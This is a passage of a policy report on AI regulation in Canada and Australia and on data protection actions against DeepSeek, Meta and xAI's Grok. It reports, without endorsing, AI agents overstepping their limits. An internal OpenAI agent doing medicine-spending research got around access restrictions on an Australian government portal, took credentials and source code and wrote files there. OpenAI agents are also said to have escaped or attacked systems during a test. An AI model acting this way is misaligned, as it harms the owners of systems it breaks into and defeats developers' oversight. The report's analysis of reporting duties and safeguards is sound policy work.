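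| Protect personal information (C-36) | Applies to how OpenAI handled the user's data | May apply if the agents take personal information |
| Assess and reduce risks before release (AIDA, as amended) | Would have applied | Probably would not have applied until the company offered the model |

The privacy bill could therefore lead to an investigation, but only into the stolen data. If the agents took nothing but source code and passwords for machines, or just shut the servers down, there might be no grounds even for that. Neither bill would have required the developer to check beforehand whether the agents could escape.

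Canada's existing criminal law covers unauthorised use of a computer and interference with data, but a prosecutor generally has to prove intent or recklessness. Staff who set a harmless goal and believed that their agents had no internet access would have a reasonable defence. Their defence might be weaker if, like the staff at OpenAI, they had seen an alert and let the test continue.

AIDA would not have solved this problem either, so its failure explains only part of the gap. A Canadian law on internal testing would need a trigger that none of the three bills contains, such as a model's capabilities, its training compute or the tools its developer gives it.

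### What the government relies on instead

Solomon says he takes all the risks seriously. At a conference in Montreal in September, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, he described the growing appetite for AI regulation as a "good thing". He did not answer directly when asked whether AI threatens human existence. According to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), he said Canada had already taken "a lot of action" as models approached the frontier, and cited the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which received C$50 million under the national strategy. He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in safe AI developed by LawZero, the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio's non-profit.

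In November, the minister again prioritized the safety of Canadians and their children and "our privacy, and our data" when speaking about the "frontier of AI" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

These measures are useful, but together they would not provide supervision of frontier developers. The new commission would have strong powers over chatbots and personal data. The safety institute studies advanced models but has no power to demand a model from its developer or to stop its release. No single body would have both the expertise and the authority, which is also a problem in Britain.

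In Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, calls C-34 "an important first step" if the government writes and applies the regulations well. He wants chatbots to recognise signs of mental distress, point users to help and end the conversation, and he believes such rules would probably have saved many lives. That may be true of suicides linked to chatbots, the subject of the interview, but better crisis protocols would not lead to frontier safety on their own, because a regulator's experience with chatbot conversations would teach it very little about agents that attack networks.

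Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, worries about who would write stricter rules. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the American government to relax competition law so that AI companies could cooperate on safety, Gomez called the request a red flag. He said that "a few companies in Silicon Valley" should not set the standard and then shut out competitors. He wants more groups involved, and rules based on technology that exists or is foreseeable in the near future. He also objects to precise-sounding estimates of the risk of human extinction, which he considers guesses.

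Gomez's warning about regulatory capture deserves attention, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. But it is mainly an argument against letting the large laboratories write the rules, since a high capability threshold would spare most smaller firms. Gomez also has an interest, because his company, Cohere, competes with those laboratories. The government has an interest too, since it has announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere. If Cohere reached the frontier, the government would have to regulate a company in which it has a stake.

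Canada has also joined the Paris call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration led by France. The companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration calls for sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

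The declaration's text comes closer to covering the Toronto example than either bill does, because an agent that escapes a test is plainly a control incident. But a company that didn't report the escape would break only a voluntary commitment, and Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa supports the declaration's content but thinks it will fail without regulators to follow it up. He cited the experience of families in Tumbler Ridge as evidence that voluntary standards don't work well.

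### Where the bills stand

C-34 passed its second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, on October 29, 2026, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*. The House of Commons heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in mid-November. Rebel News is a partisan opponent of the bill, but the date it gives for the vote fits the committee's schedule.

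The hearings have mostly been about children and free speech. On November 19 a pediatrician, Charlotte Moore Hepburn, told the committee that chatbots had given detailed advice on how to swallow large numbers of pills, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). Conservative members and civil liberties groups fear that companies will remove lawful speech to avoid penalties. Miller has said he is open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

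One suggested amendment would bring C-34 slightly closer to AIDA. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, told another committee that generative AI companies should have to show that they have tested their systems, according to HeadTopics' *MPs Told AI Worsens Domestic Abuse, Deepfakes and Medical Gender Bias*. The proposal arose in a study of deepfakes and abuse, and it would have to be much broader to require tests for cyberattacks or loss of control.

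After the committee, C-34 still has to pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate. The government expects setting up the regulator to take about 18 months, so if the bill passed in spring 2027, enforcement might begin in late 2028. According to the law firm Torys (2026), the delay is partly because the Cabinet must first appoint the commission's members and establish an office, and the commission must then publish each draft regulation for comment.

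C-36 is further behind. It was still at second reading on November 16, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026), and no later progress has been confirmed. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports Geist's estimate that the bill will not take effect until about 2030.

The government said AI had assisted an apparent attack on federal systems in late November or early December, which affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system. Solomon gave no details of the investigation, so it is unclear whether a frontier model was involved. On December 3 he announced C$2 million for the safety institute to research AI-enabled attacks and the security of agents, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*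 (2026). He also said the world urgently needs a "technology stability board", modelled on the international body that monitors the financial system, but would not say whether other governments had agreed to create one.

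## Australia: an AI agent's breach of a government portal and the planned regulator

Australia has no law in force that gives frontier AI developers special safety duties, but the government plans to introduce one in Parliament in 2027. It first promised national AI standards in July 2026. In September it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. In November it announced that the standards would include independent testing, incident reports and a regulator that can impose penalties.

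### Policy before the breach

Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) took comments on them until October 4. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment*, the guardrails were meant to make companies test AI used in high-risk settings, be open about it and accept responsibility for it.

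The proposal covered general-purpose models as well as "high-risk settings". *Mandatory Guardrails*, an advocacy group's summary, describes the guardrails as applying to all AI models and systems, and to the companies that develop or use them. It also says the government's paper acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, for example through weapons.

ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* reports that in late 2024 a Senate committee asked for a dedicated AI law that would explicitly list general-purpose models as high-risk. The reasons quoted in TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* are mostly about secrecy, market power, copyright and personal data. The law would still have made frontier developers test their models regardless of how customers used them.

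In August 2025 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety publicised a "stress test" of Australian law, in which 64 experts considered five threats from AI. Its lead author, Greg Sadler, said that the medicines regulator could deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but that nobody was in charge of general-purpose models (as quoted in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025)). In the group's own version of the release, 80% of the experts called existing measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents inadequate, and 11% called them adequate. The group campaigns for stricter rules and the experts were not a random sample, so the percentages are weak evidence of expert opinion in general, but the test did identify the right problem ten months before the breach.

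On December 2, 2025, the government released a National AI Plan and paused work on the mandatory guardrails, as businesses had wanted, according to Johnson (2025) in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), commits the government to assessing whether existing laws suit AI and to taking "targeted action against specific harms", including a review of consumer law.

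The plan also provided A$30 million for an advisory AI Safety Institute without statutory powers. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the idea of looking for gaps before writing new law, but Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared this approach to regulating drones with road rules, because agents carry out tasks and do not just produce text.

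Looking for gaps first is sensible when small failures reveal them early, but it is riskier for frontier models, where the first clear evidence of a gap may be a serious incident. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, seemed to recognise this in a speech about the new institute, when he warned that a government that waits for undeniable evidence may act too late. But the government's April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), still treated established laws as the foundation of its approach.

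In *AI in Australia's interests* (July 2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and two ministers, Ayres and Charlton, promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Albanese argued in a speech with the same title that Australia can set terms for AI companies because it can offer the land, energy and computing power they need. A new Office of AI in his department would coordinate the design of the standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). By then OpenAI's agent had already entered the portal, but the government did not know.

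### What the agent did

On June 18, 2026, an internal OpenAI model was researching Australian spending on medicines. One of its sources was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, with figures on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, when the model ran into access restrictions, it tried other methods and got into non-public parts of the site.

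There it retrieved aggregate health statistics, source code, internal file names, technical information about the system, and credentials (things like passwords and access keys). It also wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records, and Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that it had obtained no personal details.

Albanese called the direct consequences minor. That seems fair with regard to privacy, but an intruder can use stolen credentials to enter other systems, and a file left on a server can cause harm later. No confirmed account explains what the agent's files contained or whether the credentials would have worked elsewhere.

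Accounts also differ on how many systems the agent reached. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, lists Services Australia and three other systems. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports a total of three government websites.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during an internal review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, but the company did not formally tell the government until about a week later. It did so on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox at Services Australia. The Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a blog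 that tracks AI incidents.

Services Australia then took four days to investigate and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. This may be why some reports say the government learned of the breach in mid-September. OpenAI apologised on September 29 for the breach and for its slow response.

The harm was not systemic, because no service failed and nothing spread. But the same behaviour could do much more damage elsewhere. The agent had a harmless research task, met a restriction and looked for a way around it, and it might do the same in a hospital's records or a bank's payment system. The breach happened about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Unlike that test, the research task did not ask the model to attack anything.

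### Why existing laws did so little

#### Computer crime

Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to access or modify restricted data without authorisation. The agent's conduct fits the physical part of that offence quite well, since the site restricted access to some files and the agent accessed them anyway. The offence can also apply to people abroad if the result of their conduct occurs in Australia, so distance is not the main obstacle.

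The mental element of the offence is much harder to prove. The prosecutor must show that the defendant meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be charged. OpenAI is a legal person, but its staff had asked for research on medicine spending, and the company says the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

A court can attribute intention to a company if its senior managers authorised the offence, or if its culture encouraged or tolerated such conduct. A prosecutor might try to prove the latter with internal records showing that OpenAI knew its agents often bypassed restrictions and let them continue. The records would have to predate June 18, when the agent entered the Australian site. OpenAI's staff failed to act on a monitoring alert before the Hugging Face attack, but that alert came on June 27, so it can't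 prove what the company knew when the agent entered the site.

Another offence covers people who change data without authorisation and are reckless about whether the change causes damage. The defendant must still know that the change was unauthorised, and there is no confirmed evidence that the agent's files damaged anything.

#### Data breach notification

Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people concerned if a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause those people serious harm. On the public evidence, this duty did not apply. Aggregate statistics do not normally identify anyone, and OpenAI's review found no access to medical records. A username among the credentials might identify a staff member, but serious harm to that person would be hard to show.

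If the break-in had involved personal records, Services Australia would have had to notify the patients because it held the information, but it seems to have known nothing about the break-in until OpenAI's email arrived. OpenAI knew from August but would probably have had no duty under this rule to report it.

#### Critical infrastructure

Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, and many others within 72 hours. The rules apply to assets in listed sectors, such as hospitals, electricity networks and some data storage. A website that publishes health statistics is probably not covered, since doctors can treat patients and Medicare can pay claims without it. Even if an agent broke into a power station's systems, the operator would have to report the breach, not the company whose agent broke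 in.

The advocacy paper *Cyber Security Legislative Package* had asked the government to add AI systems and models to the definition of critical data assets. This change would require operators to report attacks on their models, but it would not clearly cover an agent that attacks someone else.

#### What the police and the companies said

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary hearing that companies decide for themselves whether to report breaches by their agents. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

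Officials have not said whether OpenAI committed a crime. HeadTopics writes that the agent got the data "without breaking any current law", but does not attribute this to any official. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, but they gave no opinion on whether the breach was legal.

*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

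The police answer is odd because the victim was a government agency, which could have made the report itself. The government may have thought it could not prove intent, or preferred OpenAI's cooperation to a long court case. Either way, nobody has tested the law. "No law was broken" is a reasonable guess about how a prosecution would end, but no court, prosecutor or police force is known to have reached that conclusion.

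### The announcement of November 10

The government commissioned a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on November 10. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* give the subject as "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident", so the review focused more on the government's response than on what went wrong at OpenAI. The department ran it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, whose handling of the email was under review.

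Many of the recommendations therefore concern government agencies, which should disconnect systems that do not need to be online, improve their staff's knowledge of AI and be clearer about when to pass on incident reports. These steps would reduce the damage from an agent, whoever built it. Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but the portal's own defences had not revealed the breach in 84 days. Outsiders cannot check his claim because the government has not released the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

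The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but this committed it to less than some headlines suggested. Recommendation 3, which Bot Mutiny quotes from the department's website, is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no duty and set no start date.

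On the same day, Albanese went further than the review. He said legislation would set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia and establish a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

| Measure | The government's position | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Companies will have to notify the government rapidly | The deadline, when it starts to run and how serious an incident must be |
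| Independent evaluation | Companies will have to allow it, and the AI Safety Institute will carry it out | Access to unreleased models and to laboratories abroad |
| Safety regulator | A new body will be able to impose "significant penalties" | The size of the penalties, and any power to inspect a company or stop a model |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Officials will consider it | Whether to create it, and almost all of its terms |

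*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists the four remaining obligations in the planned standards. Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks from their models, publish a safety framework and keep it up to date, and respond to later changes in the standards. The last duty would let the government raise the requirements as models improve.

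So also describes the regulator as already established, but it was still planned on November 20, when EconoTimes published *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

#### Which companies and models

According to ABC News, Australian government documents use "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced models that exist at a given time. A company could not use this description to decide whether it has duties. The final law will need a list, a capability test, a compute threshold or some combination of them. The announcement contains none of these and does not define systemic risk.

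The words "all stages of development and deployment" matter more because the model that entered the Medicare site was an internal one, which many of the laws and bills in other countries would not clearly cover. If the Australian law applies to any company that does business in Australia, and covers everything the company develops, OpenAI would have duties even for a model it does not sell there. As in other countries, enforcement against a foreign laboratory would depend mostly on fines and market access. The law would probably not cover a developer that does no business in Australia, even if its agents attacked Australian systems.

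Few parts of the plan make Australia the "first mover" that Albanese called it, though the criminal offence may be one. South Korea's safety duties had already been in force since January, and the EU also has binding rules on the most capable models.

### How the reporting duty could work

If the law had been in force in June 2026 with a 24-hour deadline that began when a company learned of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within a day of discovering it in August. It reported the breach on September 10, between 10 and 40 days after the discovery, depending on the date in August. That report would have met California's 15-day limit if OpenAI had discovered the breach on August 26 or later.

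As with South Korea's 24-hour rule, neither deadline would have helped before OpenAI discovered the breach. The obligation to maintain security controls during development is therefore probably just as important as the deadlines. The regulator could, for example, require developers to review the logs of any agent with internet access within a few days.

Recommendation 3 covers cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. This is much better than requiring reports only after deaths or large losses, since the Medicare breach caused neither. But developers routinely see models cheat on small tasks, and a regulator would get more reports than it could handle if every case counted. A workable rule would require a report when an agent gets past an access restriction on somebody else's system, regardless of what information it obtains.

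The duty also needs to specify where notifications should be sent. Albanese said the national standards, due by the end of 2026, would require a proper method of notification, which would prevent another email to a general inbox. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* describes a duty to inform "affected parties". Whether these include private victims matters because a hospital, for example, needs to change its passwords as soon as possible and may not hear from the government in time.

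#### Protection for companies that report

Recommendation 4 is that the government consider protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. These would be modelled on the existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies share about a cyber incident. A parliamentary committee on AI has since made a similar proposal. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a regulator could not use a company's compulsory report to penalise it, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence.

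In the Medicare case, Services Australia confirmed the breach through its own checks, so a regulator could perhaps have built a case without relying on the email. Showing what OpenAI's staff knew and when would have been much harder, because that evidence is inside the company. The protection would therefore sometimes prevent the state from winning a penalty it deserved. That is probably worth accepting, since a company that expects a fine for every honest report has a reason not to look for incidents. But the protection should not cover late reports, or a company could wait three months to report and still be protected.

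### Who would examine the models

The AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments, and the new regulator would punish companies that refuse them. This improves on Britain's system, in which the institute that tests models relies on companies' goodwill. The Australian arrangement would work only if the two bodies shared information quickly and the institute had enough staff. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the work. Australia's institute started with A$30 million in total, whereas Britain's has roughly $80 million a year.

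In its final report, which contains 46 recommendations, the parliamentary committee proposed a more demanding form of evaluation. The committee wants evaluators embedded in a laboratory, with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. Such an evaluator could have seen an internal model's logs in June, whereas someone testing a finished model shortly before release would probably have missed the incident.

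Frontier laboratories are not in Australia, so the committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would leave Australia relying on a foreign institute that may have no legal right to enter the laboratory and may not be free to share what it finds. Australia would still learn more this way than from testing the public product, provided the law sets out what happens when the foreign institute cannot get access.

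### The "failure to prevent" offence

Recommendation 8 is for the Attorney-General's Department to consider two changes to the criminal law, which the government could combine. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other is a new offence for a company that develops a model which "engages in harmful conduct", if the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, no other country has legislated liability on those terms.

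The main obstacle to prosecution under the present law is proving that someone at the company wanted the agent to break in. The new offence would require proof only that the company had developed the model, that the model had done something harmful and that reasonable precautions were missing. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

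Australia already has an offence like this for bribery. Since 2024, a company has been criminally liable if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. That offence relies on a person doing something that is already a crime. Because an AI agent cannot commit a crime, the new law would have to define harmful conduct. If the definition required serious damage or the theft of personal data, the offence would not cover the Medicare breach that inspired it. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the breach.

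As worded, the recommendation also seems to require the prosecutor to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, whereas under the bribery offence the company has to prove that its procedures were adequate. The bribery approach suits AI better in one respect, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence, including logs, test results and staff messages. But it would mean convicting a company that could not prove its innocence, and lawyers will object to that when nobody has agreed what precautions AI developers should take.

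#### What reasonable steps might mean

A court could ask what a careful developer would have done about the Medicare task at each stage:

1. **Before the task.** Test whether the model tries to get around restrictions when an assignment is difficult, and correct this if it does.
2. **When setting up the agent.** Let it read public web pages, but block actions that a research task does not need, such as writing files to somebody else's server.
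3. **While it works.** Stop the agent automatically, or alert a person, if it starts looking for another way in after a website has refused it access.
4. **Afterwards.** Read the logs soon enough to limit the damage. OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover the breach.

The second step looks the least burdensome and would probably have prevented the worst of what happened. But an agent that cannot fill in a form or upload a document is less useful, and software can't always tell a harmless upload from a harmful one. A court would also have to judge OpenAI by what people knew in June 2026. The company could say that no agent had done this to a government before, but the prosecutor could answer that Australian experts had considered unauthorised agent actions a year earlier. Since the summer's incidents, a company would have little basis for claiming that such a breach was a surprise.

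The planned standards could settle much of this in advance if they listed the precautions a developer must take, since a company that followed them would have good evidence that its steps were reasonable. But companies might then take only the listed precautions. The law could avoid this by treating compliance as evidence, not as a complete defence.

Edison notes that the government has not decided how much a company must have known, or how negligent it must have been, to commit the offence. Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies are involved. If one company publishes a model's weights, another fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, and a third connects it to the internet, all three contributed to what the model does next. The recommendation refers only to the company responsible for developing the model, which could mean the first, the second or both.

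#### Whether a criminal penalty would add anything

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people who run them should be criminally liable. He has a point about fines, but the offence in Recommendation 8 applies to companies, which a court cannot imprison, so the usual sentence would be another fine. A conviction would harm a company's reputation and perhaps its chances of winning government contracts. Parliament would also have to make directors liable to achieve what Walsh wants.

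The other option, criminal penalties for serious breaches of the regulations, would probably be easier to use. If a company learned that its agent had broken into a hospital's computer systems and deliberately hid this from the regulator, the prosecutor would need to prove that the company knew and hid it, but not that better precautions would have stopped the agent. This option depends on clear duties in the rest of the bill. The "failure to prevent" offence would still be useful for harm that the drafters of the regulations did not foresee.

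### The route to a bill in 2027

The legislation will also include renewable energy requirements for data centres and copyright protections. Putting these in the same bill as the safety duties gives the government bargaining power, because AI companies want to build data centres and train models in Australia, but it also ties the safety duties to a harder dispute over copyright. The government has refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law for training. Senator Pocock, who dissented from part of the parliamentary committee's report, wants no changes to copyright law for three years.

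Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia attracts some of the computing used to train frontier models, and she sees copyright as the first barrier. Inspectors could enter a training site near Sydney more easily than one in Texas, and the committee recommends that Australian agencies get early access to models that companies train in the country. But a government that is competing for data centres may hesitate to fine the companies that build them. The reporting duty does not require any training in Australia, since a company with Australian customers could comply from anywhere.

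The opposition welcomed the announcement, though its cybersecurity spokesman, Aaron Violi, wants safeguards that do not stifle innovation. OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the law. The Cabinet had approved the plan only on the morning of the announcement, and government sources would not confirm whether it had consulted any AI companies first. Most of the negotiation over deadlines, definitions and penalties is therefore probably still to come.

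## Data protection law: what it reaches and what it misses

All nine countries discussed so far have passed data protection laws, and several of their privacy regulators have already acted against large AI developers. Privacy regulators have staff, legal powers and years of experience with foreign technology companies, while Australia has yet to create its AI safety regulator. But privacy regulators can use their powers only where personal data is involved, and personal data may have little to do with what makes a model dangerous.

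### How a data protection law works

The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is a typical data protection law. It applies when an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Processing includes almost anything an organisation can do with data, from collecting it to deleting it. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

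Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on posts copied from public websites. The posts contain names and opinions, so the developer needs a lawful basis, a legally accepted reason for processing them. Consent is one, but asking millions of people for it is impractical. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, thinks only "legitimate interests" can justify training on copied web data, according to Edwin Coe's *The Law and AI*. The developer must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people in the data do not outweigh its own. Sensitive data, such as health records, needs a second justification.

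The developer must also tell people what it does with their data, let them object, keep the data secure, and avoid reusing it for an incompatible purpose. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the developer must assess that risk beforehand and consult the ICO if it cannot reduce the risk enough. It normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the ICO, and it must also tell the people affected if they face a high risk.

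The ICO can demand information, carry out assessments, order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (ICO, 2026). For a developer with annual turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine is £400 million, far more than South Korea's AI Basic Act allows.

Some of these duties can continue after training if the finished model contains personal data. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* explains that the ICO decides this case by case, asking whether someone could use the model to single out a person, link records about them or extract their data. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*, the ICO said in an earlier consultation that a filter that stops a chatbot from revealing a home address is not enough to delete the address.

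### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek launched its chatbot service in South Korea in January 2025. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced an investigation on February 7, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service, and the company stopped new downloads from February 15, Asia Business Daily reports. People who already had the app could keep using it.

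On April 24 the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano, a cloud company in the ByteDance group. Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* cites Nam Seok, the PIPC's head of investigations, as saying that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek did so without informing its users or obtaining their permission.

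The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete those prompts from Volcano, improve its security and appoint a representative in South Korea. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), if DeepSeek accepted within 10 days, the recommendations would have the same effect as a correction order, and the company would have to report its progress within 60 days. This may be why some accounts call them an order. Lee's *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (2025) reports that the PIPC could open a formal investigation if DeepSeek refused.

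DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and resumed downloads on April 28. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes DeepSeek's acceptance of the recommendations as partial. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on November 27, 2025. The reported recommendations changed how DeepSeek handled data but did not require it to change what its model could do.

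The PIPC used a stronger remedy in January 2025, when it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers on their risk of having too little money in their accounts (PIPC, 2025). Alipay had built the model on personal information received without the necessary consent. An order like this removes a model's capabilities, at least if no copies exist elsewhere, but the regulator can issue one only when the company obtained or used the data improperly.

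### Meta in Brazil

Meta's new privacy policy covering the use of personal data to train generative AI took effect in Brazil on June 26, 2024, according to Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data*. Six days later, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD (2024), ordered Meta to stop the training as a precaution. The order suspended the relevant part of the policy and all processing of personal data for training generative AI in Meta's products, according to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD determina suspensão cautelar do tratamento de dados pessoais* (2024).

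The ANPD acted against Meta under the general data protection law. A commentary in Migalhas, a Brazilian legal publication, identifies the main problems as a lack of transparency and the difficulty people faced in using their legal right to object to the training. The use of data about children and third parties was another concern. The ANPD acted before a final decision on whether Meta had broken the law, and *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (Data Privacy Brasil, 2024) argues that Brazil's rules on administrative procedure allowed this.

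Meta had five business days to comply with the ANPD's order before facing a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day, according to *Meta training AI models on citizen data gets a hard não* (2024). Its profit in the first quarter of 2024 was $12.3 billion, or about $135 million a day, so the fine alone gave it little reason to obey. But Meta asked for meetings with the ANPD within two days of the order.

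At the end of August the ANPD lifted the suspension, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object to the use of their data. Meta still could not use data from the accounts of under-18s. The order delayed the training by about two months and led to these safeguards. It did not apply to models that Meta had already trained and released.

### Grok in Canada and the United Kingdom

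On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI introduced a button on the social media platform X that let users edit images, including other people's, with its chatbot Grok. Within days users were making sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children.

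The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened complaints against xAI and X Corp., which runs X, on January 15, 2026. On June 11, it reported two violations of the federal privacy law in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It found that the companies had not obtained valid consent from the people in the images, and that they had used personal information in a way a reasonable person would not consider appropriate.

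The companies replied that users were responsible because they had written the prompts. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had collected the photographs, built and hosted the tool, and offered it as a commercial service. It did not matter that the images were fake, since they were still about identifiable people.

The companies' impact assessments had not prevented the harm. xAI recognised that someone could use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it did not consider that large numbers of users might do so. It rated the periodic creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. X Corp. did not add the image model introduced in July 2025 to its assessment until March 2026.

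The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked. They refused, saying that new safeguards made a suspension unnecessary. They agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring, but the commissioner did not consider the complaint resolved. Canada's present law lets the commissioner investigate and make recommendations, but not issue binding orders. Bill C-36 proposes a regulator that could issue them.

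The ICO opened formal investigations into xAI and X's Irish company on February 3, 2026. It wanted to know whether they had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built adequate safeguards into Grok. In October the investigations were still open and had produced no findings.

Governments also used other laws against Grok, and those actions are not evidence of what data protection law can do:

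| Authority | Kind of law | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Data protection | Found violations and recommended suspending the image tool |
| ICO | Data protection | Opened investigations into xAI and X's Irish company |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online safety | Opened an investigation into X over the spread of the images |
| Indonesia | Blocking | Banned Grok and later lifted the ban |

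Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* explains that Ofcom could not directly investigate xAI, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. The ICO could, because xAI processes personal data. SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) reports that Britain also made it unlawful to create or request such images from February 6, 2026. But that rule concerns the people who make them.

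### What regulators have achieved

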